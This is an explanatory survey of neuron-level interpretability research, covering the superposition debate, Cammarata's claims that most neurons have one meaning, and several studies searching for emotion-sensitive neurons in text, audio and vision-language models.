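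A search can also miss a neuron because of wording. Cammarata's essay mentions a neuron that tracks the righteousness people feel when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. This is clearly a feeling, but a search for the six basic emotions wouldn't find it. A search by similarity of meaning might, if it included pride or satisfaction. Conversely, a search for "anger" will return neurons that respond only to the word, which are cue units in the sense used earlier.

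### Why superposition turned researchers away from neurons

All these methods assume that a neuron responds to something that can be described. By 2023 many researchers doubted this. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gives the standard account of why. It notes that some neurons correspond cleanly to features of the input, but that this seems rare in large language models.

The reason, on this account, is geometric. Two numbers have room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can fit a third concept in if it tolerates some overlap. Suppose it stores joy, anger and fear in two neurons, as directions 120 degrees apart:

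joy = (1, 0), anger = (−0.5, 0.87), fear = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only anger is present, the neurons hold −0.5 and 0.87. The reading along the anger direction is 1, and the readings for joy and fear are both −0.5. If later layers ignore negative readings, they recover anger perfectly. When joy and anger occur together, the neurons hold 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings for joy and anger are both 0.5 instead of 1. If most concepts are absent from most texts, such overlaps are rare, and the network gains more from representing the extra concept than it loses from the weaker readings.

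A researcher who looked at these two neurons one at a time would struggle to give either a single meaning. Joy, anger and fear all change the first neuron, and the second is high for anger and low for fear. In a real layer, the concepts that share a neuron might be as unrelated as grief, tax law and the letter q. If they share it only because they rarely occur together, the examples that activate the neuron most strongly have no common theme. Researchers would first have to recover the directions that represent the concepts, and they trained sparse autoencoders to do that.

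The measurements seemed to confirm this. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in a small one-layer model Anthropic studied in 2023 scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the person rating it couldn't form any hypothesis. His own project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

However, a neuron can have several meanings without superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists ways this can happen. The simplest is that the network stores its concepts at right angles to each other, but along directions that don't line up with the neurons. If joy were the direction (0.7, 0.7) and anger (0.7, −0.7), both neurons would respond to both emotions, even though two neurons are enough to store two concepts without overlap.

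### The cat-and-car neuron again

Cammarata helped establish the case for superposition and now thinks it was mostly a mistake. With Chris Olah and others, he wrote *Zoom In* (2020), a study of InceptionV1, an image network trained on objects. They found that they could understand many of its neurons, including some that had looked inscrutable at first. One exception became famous because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

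In his 2026 essay, Cammarata describes looking at the neuron's images again and asking what single thing they might show. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

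The extra cases are important because a clever person can find a common theme in almost any collection. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic response to the essay, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and suggests that these might all be manufactured in Italy. That would be a real discovery if the neuron also responded to Italian typewriters and ignored German sports cars, but without such a check it only describes the examples already collected. "V shape" has passed some checks of this kind, though only for one neuron.

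Cammarata's broader explanation is that InceptionV1 learned badly in its late layers. He retrained it with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable before the retraining, and he reports that 99% to 100% are now. He also revisited the one circuit that *Zoom In* had presented as superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread into several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He says no later neuron uses that combination.

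He proposes *recursive generalization* instead of superposition. In this account, a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron could easily conclude that it has two unrelated meanings.

He also trained versions of the image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, not neurons that combined unrelated things. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars, where a larger one had several for specific kinds. If emotion works the same way, a small language model would have a neuron for unpleasantness in general, and a larger one would have separate neurons for resentment, dread and homesickness. The sentiment neuron in the small network of 2017 fits this pattern,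 but one case is weak support, and such a neuron is also compatible with superposition.

### What the audits counted

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% of the model's *neuron poles* have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

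A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, explains. Neurons in models like this one have two signs because each of them computes two weighted sums of the stream, a gate g and a second sum u, and outputs

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + exp(−g))

SiLU(g) is near zero when g is well below zero, and close to g when g is well above it. The gate therefore determines whether the neuron responds, and u determines the sign. With g = 4, the activation is about 11.8 if u is 3 and about −11.8 if u is −3. A positive activation adds the neuron's list of numbers to the stream and a negative one subtracts it, so it makes sense to examine positive and negative activations separately.

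Counting poles separately also makes the result look cleaner. A neuron that responds to joy at its positive end and to tax law at its negative end has two unrelated meanings, but it counts as two units with one meaning each when poles are counted. A figure of 90% of poles therefore can't be read as 90% of neurons.

Cammarata also audited GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons and no gates, so its neurons have hardly any negative pole to separate. Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had just one main meaning, a figure with a sampling error of about four percentage points. The 1.7% figure from 2023 also came from GPT-2 XL, so comparing it with the 70% is fairer than comparing it with the Qwen result. The two figures still measure different things, since a neuron can have one main meaning even if its description predicts its activations poorly. Zvi Mowshowitz,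 who blogs as thezvi, similarly says that the more widely quoted jump from 1.7% to 90% was not a like-for-like comparison.

Cammarata acknowledges that much depends on the threshold. A neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. Whether the neuron has one meaning depends on how weak a response the auditor counts and how broadly the auditor defines a topic. Cammarata considers the single percentage a rough guide and says he kept it because early reviewers wanted a number.

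### Nanda's objections and the technical paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines "a single meaning" too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

He also argues that knowing some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee the whole picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. This objection would apply even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, because it concerns combinations. The emotion words in CLIP include a harmless example, jealousy, which neither the success neuron nor the grumpy neuron suggests on its own.

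In the essay, Cammarata partly anticipates the complaint about looseness. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he says researchers should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, which probably sit together because they are similar in how the network processes them. Elsewhere he calls monosemanticity, the property of having one meaning, "almost the wrong question", and prefers to study what a neuron lets through. This answers Nanda by changing the standard, but it requires a way to determine which meanings are similar for the network without relying on the researcher's ingenuity.

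In "Neurons as an Interpretable Basis", published on 10 November 2026, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons caused a given neuron's response and which later neurons used the result. They then group responses with similar wiring into *modes*. Responses to two passages that look unrelated to a reader belong to the same mode if the same neurons are involved before and after. Most of the neurons studied had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The paper acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic (they have more than one meaning).

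They tested a different model from the one in the essay, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups, and the model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They also ablated neurons and replaced their activations with ones that a model had predicted from each neuron's description. When the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73% of the damage that the method could have undone.

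That experiment is better evidence for a description than a rater's opinion that it sounds right, because a bad description would not have repaired the network. But the evidence applies to strong activations. Weak activations have little effect on the average loss on ordinary text, and an average can hide the rare cases that worry Nanda.

The group inneratom-ai checked the sparsity result on 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each model needed for a token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons. Goodfire had left one always-active group of neurons untouched. With that group included, Goodfire's model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. These results come from a newcomer's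 blog post, and no one has yet replicated them. They concern how many neurons matter, not whether each has one meaning. Inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% claim separately.

Other work supports a milder version of Cammarata's view. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer with a few active features at a time. Many of the learned features were copies of individual neurons, and the strongest neuron activations were about as interpretable as the features. The transcoders also contained many interpretable concepts that no neuron matched, though what they learned beyond the neurons varied between training runs.

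### Feelings and personas among the neurons

In a passage that thezvi reproduces, Cammarata writes that neurons that track a feeling or a social cue, such as the righteous bargain-hunter, are some of the most common his team has found. He gives no count, but if he's right, emotion neurons in a large model are hard to look for because there are too many. A search for "the anger neuron" would turn up dozens of narrow ones, for anger at a sibling, at a referee or at a software update, with no obvious way to choose among them.

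The audits can't show which of these neurons represent emotion, because a neuron passes if it has one main function, whatever that function is. A neuron that responds only to the word "furious" passes as easily as one that tracks a character's unspoken anger, or one that makes the model's own reply angrier. A high pass rate also doesn't mean that every emotion has a neuron. A model could represent homesickness as a direction across hundreds of neurons that each have one clear meaning, such as letters, kitchens or railway stations.

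The Neuron Persona Library (2026) tested whether single neurons change a language model's replies. The study raised and then lowered the activation of each of the model's 442,368 feed-forward neurons, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" after each change. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or just under 4%, the model said that it was someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

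Changing a single neuron can sometimes change how a model describes itself, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that neurons are too entangled to matter individually. It is less clear what we can learn about the neuron from this, because forcing it to an extreme value may produce effects it never has in normal use. Pushing the residual stream equally hard in a random direction might also produce some strange personas. Comparing the two would show how much of the effect depends on the neuron itself.

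The library sorts replies by identity, so it doesn't measure emotion directly. If the model introduces itself as a grieving widow, the neuron involved might represent grief, widows or the way some novels open. Someone looking for an emotion neuron would need to increase its activation while the model answers questions unrelated to its identity, and check whether the answers still express grief without the widow persona.

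## Emotion neurons in text-only language models, found by selectivity and by contribution

The published searches for emotion neurons in language models start from labelled text or from instructions that name an emotion, rather than from automated descriptions. Some researchers measure selectivity, which is how differently a neuron responds to different emotions, while others measure contribution, which is how much its output pushes the network towards one emotion. A neuron can score high on one measure and low on the other, which is one reason the studies disagree.

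### Neurons that follow people's ratings of emotions

In *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, Li, Su and colleagues (2023) investigated whether a network can learn what emotions mean from language alone. They examined 36,864 neurons in RoBERTa, a transformer trained to fill in words missing from ordinary text.

The researchers trained a prompt for each of 27 emotions instead of writing questions such as "Does this comment express remorse?" Each prompt was a string of made-up tokens. For remorse, they adjusted the tokens, but not RoBERTa's own weights, until RoBERTa filled a blank with "yes" after remorseful Reddit comments and "no" after others. Accuracy on new comments ranged from 68% for realization to 96% for gratitude.

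They then ran RoBERTa on each prompt without any comment and recorded the activations, which gave 27 numbers per neuron. They also had people rate the 27 emotions on 14 attributes: valence, arousal, resemblance to each of six facial expressions, and six attributes describing what typically causes the emotion.

They matched neurons with attributes by comparing differences between emotions. Suppose people rate the valence of joy, gratitude and grief at 8, 7 and 2. The differences are 1 for joy and gratitude, 6 for joy and grief, and 5 for gratitude and grief. A neuron with activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for the same emotions has differences of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7. Both sets of differences rank the three pairs in the same order, so the neuron matches valence perfectly. A neuron with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 has the same differences and matches equally well, although it is most active for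 grief. The "valence neurons" therefore include neurons for pleasantness and neurons for unpleasantness.

For each attribute, Li and colleagues set the 1,500 to 6,000 best-matching neurons to zero while RoBERTa judged comments. This reduced accuracy more than zeroing the same number of random neurons. The difference was largest at 4,000 neurons, about 11% of the total. The effect was significant for at least some group sizes for all but two of the 14 attributes, resemblance to a disgusted face and an attribute the researchers call self-relativity.

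They also had people judge how similar the 27 emotions are to one another and estimated how much each attribute mattered in these judgements. Attributes that mattered more in these judgements tended to have neurons that mattered more in RoBERTa, with an average correlation of 0.47.

This search used labels twice, in the comments that trained the prompts and in the ratings used to select neurons. Li and colleagues also selected the neurons for their response to the trained prompts, then tested them with the same prompts. A neuron that helps RoBERTa process these prompts could therefore pass both steps without responding to emotional text in general. They tested only emotion tasks, so it's unclear whether zeroing the neurons would have hurt performance on other yes-or-no questions just as much.

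These neurons are not specific to particular emotions either. The researchers found no evidence that the 27 tasks fell into separate groups, with some relying heavily on an attribute's neurons and others hardly at all. This supports the view that large, overlapping populations of neurons help with emotion judgements in general, rather than individual neurons each representing a single emotion such as remorse.

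### Ranking neurons by what they add

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* studies how models write emotional text rather than how they recognise it. The researchers mainly used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions. They had GPT-4o-mini write 160 everyday situations, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, making 480 texts. They barred explicit emotion words from the texts.

The model replied to each text six times, with a different emotion each time. In one example, the user describes a brainstorming session that led to a successful product launch, and the instruction is "Always reply in anger." A judge, again GPT-4o-mini, classified 98.85% of the replies as expressing the requested emotion.

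The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token before each successful reply. For each situation, they subtracted the average over the six emotions, which removes what the six versions have in common, such as the brainstorming session. They then averaged the results for each emotion:

dₑ = average over situations of (stream for emotion e − average stream for all six emotions)

Scaling dₑ to length 1 gives the emotion's direction, vₑ. They calculated a separate direction for every layer.

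Next, they ranked the feed-forward neurons by how much each one adds to the stream along this direction. With aⱼ for neuron j's activation and wⱼ for the fixed list of numbers that the activation multiplies, this is

contribution of neuron j to emotion e = aⱼ × (wⱼ · vₑ)

The term in brackets is the alignment, which measures how far the neuron's output points in the emotion's direction. The researchers averaged the contribution over all the successful replies. Here is an invented example for anger:

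| Neuron | Activation | Alignment with anger | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

Neuron B ranks higher although it is much less active. A search for the neurons most active before angry replies would find A instead. Two negative values also give a positive contribution. An activation of −2 and an alignment of −0.3 give 0.6, because subtracting a list that points away from anger moves the stream towards anger.

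The contributions of all the neurons in a layer add up exactly to what its feed-forward part adds along the direction. But the formula doesn't measure selectivity. If B has an activation of 0.8 before every reply, whatever the emotion, it contributes 0.48 towards anger every time. It would rank as an anger neuron without helping to distinguish an angry reply from a happy one.

### Switching the neurons off and on

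As described earlier, zeroing the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply lowered the reading along the emotion direction. Random neurons had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that a few neurons dominate emotional expression, and report the same pattern in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their numbers for Qwen show a more gradual decline:

| Neurons zeroed per layer | Drop in emotion score, lowest to highest of six emotions | Drop with random neurons |
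| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 131 to 260 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 387 to 523 | 3.1 |
| 128 | 549 to 674 | 9.8 |
| 512 | 740 to 839 | 41.7 |

The top four neurons per layer account for 18% to 33% of the drop from zeroing 512, depending on the emotion. This is a large share for so few neurons, but most of the drop comes from the others.

The comparison with random neurons is also less informative than it looks. The researchers chose the neurons that add the most along a direction, then measured how much the reading along that direction fell without them, so some of the drop follows from how they chose the neurons. The random neurons matched the selected ones in number, but they were not chosen for how much they add.

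The researchers ran the same kind of test on attention heads, the parallel parts that make up an attention layer. In Qwen, zeroing the most important head in each layer lowered the score by 62 to 153, compared with 129 for a random head. Zeroing eight heads per layer lowered it by 434 to 562 when the heads were selected, but by only 323 when they were random. So the evidence for specialised emotion heads in Qwen is weak.

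The researchers also ran the opposite test, which they call enhancement. They removed the instruction to reply in an emotion and raised each selected neuron's activation by the difference between its average for the target emotion and its average for all six. This corrects the weakness in the ranking, since a neuron that is equally active for every emotion gets no boost. In Qwen, enhancing the top four neurons per layer raised the emotion scores by 44 to 120, compared with less than 0.1 for random neurons.

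These tests measured only activity inside the network. To change the text, the researchers assembled a circuit for each emotion from neurons and attention heads across all the layers. They measured how strongly a small push in each layer's attention or feed-forward part affected the final emotion reading, and gave the more influential parts a larger share of the circuit. The Llama circuit had a budget of 560 components, an average of ten for each of 56 parts. Circuits for different emotions shared about 6% of their neurons and about 45% of their attention heads.

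Enhancing these circuits, with no emotion in the instructions, produced the intended emotion in 99.65% of Llama's replies to new situations. Asking for the emotion worked 98.96% of the time, and adding the emotion direction to the stream worked 91.22% of the time. Results for Qwen were much worse, even with the enhancement at double strength:

| Emotion | Llama, direction added | Llama, circuit enhanced | Qwen, direction added | Qwen, circuit enhanced |
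| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | 93% | 98% | 1% | 18% |
| Sadness | 96% | 100% | 5% | 57% |
| Happiness | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Fear | 97% | 100% | 0% | 41% |
| Surprise | 68% | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Disgust | 94% | 100% | 4% | 100% |

The researchers suspect that Qwen's safety training makes it resist negative emotions when someone changes its activations directly. If so, the resistance is selective, because Qwen replied angrily 96% of the time when asked, and enhancing the disgust circuit always worked. A simpler possibility is that the settings suited Llama better.

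The researchers used random neurons as a comparison only for the internal scores. For the text, they compared circuits with prompting and with adding a direction, but not with random circuits of the same size. The Llama result shows that the selected components are enough to change the text, but not that the selection was necessary.

### An emotion or a tone of voice

The directions in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* could partly represent the emotion word in the instruction, because the six versions of each text differed in whether the model had read "anger", "fear" or another emotion word. In a plain-language summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, the researchers argue that differences in activation can come only from the emotion mechanism because the texts contain no emotion words, but this doesn't account for the word in the instruction.

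The paper's results suggest that the activations reflect the emotion word in the input, at least in early layers. A simple classifier could separate the six emotions perfectly after the first layer. The network has done little processing of the brainstorming session by then, but attention can already have copied information about the word "anger" to the last token. Later layers may turn this into a richer representation. The raw activations formed visible clusters from about the tenth layer, and soon afterwards anger was close to disgust and sadness was close to fear.

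The 99.65% also measures only the style of the replies, because GPT-4o-mini was told to judge whether that style matched the emotion, focusing on tone and attitude. The Llama circuit for anger worked on 98.75% of texts with a good outcome, so the model would answer news of a successful launch angrily. Enhancement gives the selected neurons roughly the activations they have after the instruction "Always reply in anger", so the experiment shows that these components can reproduce the effect of that instruction. The same method might well find neurons for styles unrelated to emotion, for example with the instruction "Always reply like a pirate".

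That is still an achievement, since the researchers located components that control emotional tone and used them without an instruction. The circuits affect the network's own output, which two of the four kinds of unit described at the start, cue detectors and general concepts, don't have to do. Testing whether the circuits affect more than tone would require a task where tone can't help, such as choosing between a compromise and a threat by answering with a single letter. The steering experiments in which Claude chose between activities come closer to such a test. It would also be useful to know whether the anger neurons respond when a *user* is angry, but *Do LLMs "Feel"?* tests only the model's replies.

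### Neurons that are active mostly for one emotion

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the clearest search by selectivity in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, which aimed to extend the idea of the sentiment neuron to six emotions. They had Gemini-1.5-Flash write about 300,000 short dialogues, each vividly conveying one emotion, and kept those that other models mostly labelled the same way. They then gave these dialogues to Llama-3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights and asked the models to name the emotion.

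For every feed-forward neuron, they counted how often its activation was above zero in the dialogues for each emotion. They rescaled the six rates to add up to 1, giving shares pₑ, and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σₑ pₑ ln pₑ

Entropy is highest when a neuron is equally active for all six emotions and zero when it is active for only one. Suppose a neuron is active on 30% of tokens in angry dialogues and 6% in each of the other five kinds. Dividing each rate by the sum of all six gives shares of 0.5 for anger and 0.1 for each other emotion. The neuron's entropy is then 1.50, compared with 1.79 for a neuron with no preference. Lee and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

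Because the rule uses shares, it ignores how active a neuron is overall. A neuron active on one token in 10,000, always in angry dialogues, has an entropy of zero and ranks ahead of the neuron in the example. Switching off a neuron that is so rarely active would probably change very little.

In the smaller model, Lee and colleagues found 1,882 neurons for anger, 1,629 for fear, 1,598 for disgust, 1,570 for sadness, 1,320 for happiness and 1,070 for surprise. The overlap ratio was 48% for anger and disgust, but only about 4% to 8% for happiness and either of those two. The larger model had more neurons for every emotion, from 4,976 for surprise to 8,314 for sadness, and generally less overlap. Emotion neurons were most common in the middle layers of the smaller model, and were common from the earliest layers through the middle of the larger one.

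Switching off an emotion's neurons had mixed effects on accuracy. In the smaller model, accuracy on disgusted dialogues fell from 96.11% to 37.22% without the disgust neurons. Removing the happiness neurons hardly affected accuracy on happy dialogues, and removing the anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on angry ones. In the larger model, accuracy on surprise fell from 93.17% to 73.83% without the surprise neurons, while accuracy on disgust was almost unaffected.

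Lee and colleagues think that other neurons take over when the neurons for some emotions are removed. They may be right, but the model had to choose one of six labels, so a shift in which label it favours could have the same effect. If removing the disgust neurons makes the model choose "anger" whenever it is unsure, accuracy on disgust will collapse even if the model can still tell the two emotions apart. Accuracy on anger will rise because the model will label more of the angry dialogues correctly. Most errors after removing the disgust neurons were "anger". Counting how often the model wrongly chose each label would help to separate these explanations.

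Removing the neurons for one emotion also affected others. Removing those for surprise slightly improved accuracy on happiness, which the model often confused with surprise. The model mostly mistook emotions for similar ones, such as anger for disgust or happiness for surprise, and rarely mistook unpleasant emotions for pleasant ones. Lee and colleagues compare the neuron sets for different emotions with each other but don't report a test with random neurons. The 59-point drop for disgust is probably too large to be general damage, but a smaller drop, such as the 2.44 points for fear in the larger model, could be.

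### Different neurons in the same model

*Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* describes a nearly identical search in the same Llama-3.1-8B model. It also covers metaphor, hyperbole, humour and sarcasm. The results disagree with those of Lee and colleagues about which layers matter and about what happens when researchers remove the neurons:

| | Lee and colleagues | *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* |
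| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts | Dialogues that Gemini wrote to convey one emotion vividly | DailyDialog, an existing collection of everyday dialogues |
| Main location in the 8-billion model | Middle layers | Last few layers, after about the 25th |
| Disgust neurons set to zero | Accuracy on disgust falls by 59 points | Rises by 3.5 points |
| Anger neurons set to zero | Accuracy on anger rises slightly | Rises by 7.9 points |

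The entropy formula may explain why removing the selected neurons did no harm. As printed in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, it uses the six activity rates directly, without first rescaling them to add up to 1. Under that formula, the neuron active on 30% of tokens in angry dialogues and 6% in the others scores about 1.2, while a neuron active on 99% of tokens, whatever the emotion, scores only 0.06. Low scores would therefore go to neurons that are almost always or almost never active, and these may have nothing to do with emotion. The researchers may have rescaled the rates without reporting it, in which case this explanation wouldn't apply.

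They respond to the unexpected gains with a method they call adaptive masking. It starts with a different set of neurons, the 10% whose average activation differs most between texts with the target emotion and all other texts. It weakens these neurons instead of switching them off. If accuracy doesn't fall, it tries again, selecting neurons more strictly and weakening them further.

With this method, accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points for every emotion, and by 6 to 12 points on a second dataset. The researchers tuned the method on separate examples, so the drops didn't come from tuning to the test texts. But a procedure that keeps adjusting until accuracy falls is likely to find a drop. The paper doesn't report applying the same tuning to random neurons, which would show how much of the drop comes from the choice of neurons. It also reports only the change for the target emotion, so we can't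 tell whether weakening the fear neurons leaves recognition of sadness intact.

When the researchers added activity typical of hyperbole to the emotion neurons, the model recognised all six emotions better. They take this as evidence that the model uses exaggeration as a clue to emotion. Activity typical of humour improved recognition of anger and fear but worsened recognition of happiness and surprise, so the effect depends on the kind of activity. But the researchers did not test unrelated activity for comparison, so some of the improvement could come simply from making the emotion neurons more active.

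Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, give a more general reason why these studies conflict, which is that the neurons found depend on the dataset and the prompt. Using several labelled datasets, they found roughly 100 to 200 emotion neurons per layer for each, but only about ten per layer were shared between datasets. The emotion that some neurons responded to most strongly also changed with the prompt. More neurons were shared when the prompt asked the model to identify the emotion, which suggests that some of the shared neurons respond to the instruction.

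The prompt also affects which layers contain information about emotion. A probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B identified a tweet's emotion 54% of the time when the model only read the tweet, and 79% when the prompt asked for the emotion. Maheswaran and Desarkar explain that a model about to name an emotion needs to keep that information until the end, while a model that is only continuing a text can replace it with information more useful for predicting the next word. Emotion neurons in the last layers may therefore reflect the task more than where the network generally represents emotion.

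Directions were more stable than neurons. Maheswaran and Desarkar took directions for six emotions from one dataset and used them on four others to decide which of two texts expressed a given emotion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were right between 75.5% and 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best layer in each test. The way researchers select neurons probably explains part of the difference in stability. A cut-off such as the lowest 1% can exclude a neuron after a tiny change in its score, whereas a direction changes only slightly because it gives a weight to every number in the stream.

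### A network that did learn from emotion labels

If neurons vary so much because the networks were never trained to classify emotions, training on emotion labels might make the neurons more consistent. *Lost in Activations* (Singh, De Clercq and Lefever, 2026) examined XLM-R, a network trained first on text in 100 languages and then on English sentences labelled neutral, joy, love, anger, fear or sadness. The study tested the network on sentences in Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovene.

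Singh and colleagues used "neurons" to mean the 768 numbers that represent the whole sentence in the second-to-last layer. These are part of the residual stream, not the feed-forward part. They looked for those that varied most between labels. A few neurons stood out for sadness, while joy was spread over many. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons responded to the same emotion in all four languages, and 35% responded in only one. Neurons shared by all four languages were more common for fear and joy than for love.

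Finding such neurons here is much less surprising than finding them in Llama, because training on labels pushes XLM-R's final layers to differ between emotions. XLM-R still classified emotions poorly in the four languages, with F1 scores (averaged over the labels) between 0.35 and 0.44, so the neurons may reflect its mistakes as well as the emotions. Singh and colleagues didn't switch off any of the neurons, but they suggest this as a next step. They also didn't examine XLM-R before it was trained on labels, so we don't know how many of these neurons already existed when it had only learned to predict text.

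## Emotion-sensitive neurons in language models that take in speech or images

A language model that takes in recordings could detect whether a person who said "I'm fine" sounded cheerful or furious, which a text-only model can't. Researchers have searched such models for neurons that respond to a speaker's emotion. These models usually contain a language model that was first trained on text, so the methods used on Llama apply with few changes.

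### From sound and pictures to numbers

A language model looks up the list of numbers for each text token in a table. A table can't cover every possible sound or picture, so a separate network, called an encoder, calculates the lists for those inputs.

Kimi-Audio, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, encodes speech in two ways, according to the *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (Kimi Team, 2025). One encoder, adapted from a speech recogniser, assigns each short stretch of sound to a token from a fixed set, which mostly preserves what the speaker said. The other, from the speech recogniser Whisper, outputs continuous values, which preserve more of how it sounded. The model adds the two outputs 12.5 times per second, so a four-second recording fills 50 positions in the residual stream. The written question fills further positions.

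Models process pictures similarly. In one model, an encoder called BEIT divides the picture into 196 patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A single linear layer then converts each list into the 4,096 numbers that the language model GPT-J expects at each position.

### Tracing a caption back to neurons

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied this model because its two halves were trained separately, GPT-J only on text and BEIT only on pictures. Only the linear layer between them was trained on captioned pictures. The researchers looked up the text tokens closest to the lists of numbers entering GPT-J and found that these tokens fitted the picture no better than tokens close to random lists. GPT-J itself must therefore translate the picture into words.

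To find the neurons responsible, they had the model caption a picture, took the first noun in the caption, such as "horse", and scored every feed-forward neuron:

score = Z × ∂y/∂Z

Z is the neuron's value while the model processes the picture, and y is the score the model gives to "horse" before it converts scores into probabilities. ∂y/∂Z is how much y would rise per unit of Z if Z rose slightly. If a neuron has a value of 2 and each extra unit would add 0.3 to y, the neuron gets 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is a rough estimate of how much y would fall if the neuron's value were set to 0.

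*Do LLMs "Feel"?* also multiplied a neuron's activation by its effect, but measured the effect along an emotion direction in the same layer. Schwettmann and colleagues traced the effect through all the later layers to a word in the output, so they didn't need an emotion direction or a labelled dataset.

They then used GPT-J's output layer to convert what each neuron adds to the stream into words. For one neuron that responded to pictures of horses, this produced "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". About half of the top-scoring neurons produced mostly English words. Switching off the 6,400 top-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while switching off as many random neurons in the same layers hardly changed it. Some of this drop is expected, because the ranking estimates the same effect that the test measures.

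The study always started from a noun, so in "a furious man" it would trace "man" and ignore "furious". But the same calculation works for any word, and this model would suit a search for emotion neurons that arose without labels. Training on captions changed only the linear layer, so if a neuron in GPT-J responded to angry faces, its meaning would have come from text. The 2026 study of vision-language models described earlier looked for emotion directions instead of neurons.

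### Five emotions and three speech models

*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, by Xiutian Zhao, Björn Schuller and Berrak Sisman, is the most detailed search for such neurons in speech models. The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio, and Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3 on three collections of emotional speech: IEMOCAP (dialogues performed by pairs of actors), MELD (scenes from the television series *Friends*), and MSP-Podcast (clips from podcasts). They used five categories from each collection: anger, joy, sadness, neutral, and either frustration (IEMOCAP) or surprise (MELD and MSP-Podcast).

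The models received a clip and a numbered list of the five categories, and had to answer with a number. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the list for every clip so that they wouldn't mistake a neuron that merely favours "option 3" for an anger neuron. Kimi-Audio answered correctly 56.6% of the time and Audio Flamingo 3 53.6%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Each neuron in these models has a gate, as in Qwen3-32B. Zhao and colleagues recorded only the gate's value, which shows how strongly a neuron responds but not the direction in which it changes the residual stream. They recorded it on clips that the model had classified correctly and kept separate clips for testing.

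### Four rules for choosing neurons

The search uses two statistics for each neuron and each emotion e:

P(e) = share of token positions at which the gate is above zero

M(e) = sum of the positive gate values ÷ number of token positions

P measures how often the neuron fires, and M also takes into account how strongly. The four rules are:

- **Frequency** ranks neurons by P(e).
- **Entropy** is the rule Lee and colleagues used on Llama, −Σ p log p, where p are the neuron's shares of P across the five emotions. The lowest values rank first.
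- **Mean difference** is M(e) minus the average of M for the other four emotions.
- **Contrast** is the highest P minus the second highest, and counts only towards the emotion with the highest P. Zhao had used this rule before, to look for culture-sensitive neurons in vision-language models.

Suppose neuron A fires at 90% of positions in every kind of clip, but its M is 4.0 for angry clips and 1.0 for all others. Neuron B fires at 60% of positions in angry clips and 40% in others, and its M is 0.9 for angry clips and 0.6 for others. Neuron C fires at 1% of positions in angry clips and never in others, so its M is 0.02 for angry clips and 0 for others.

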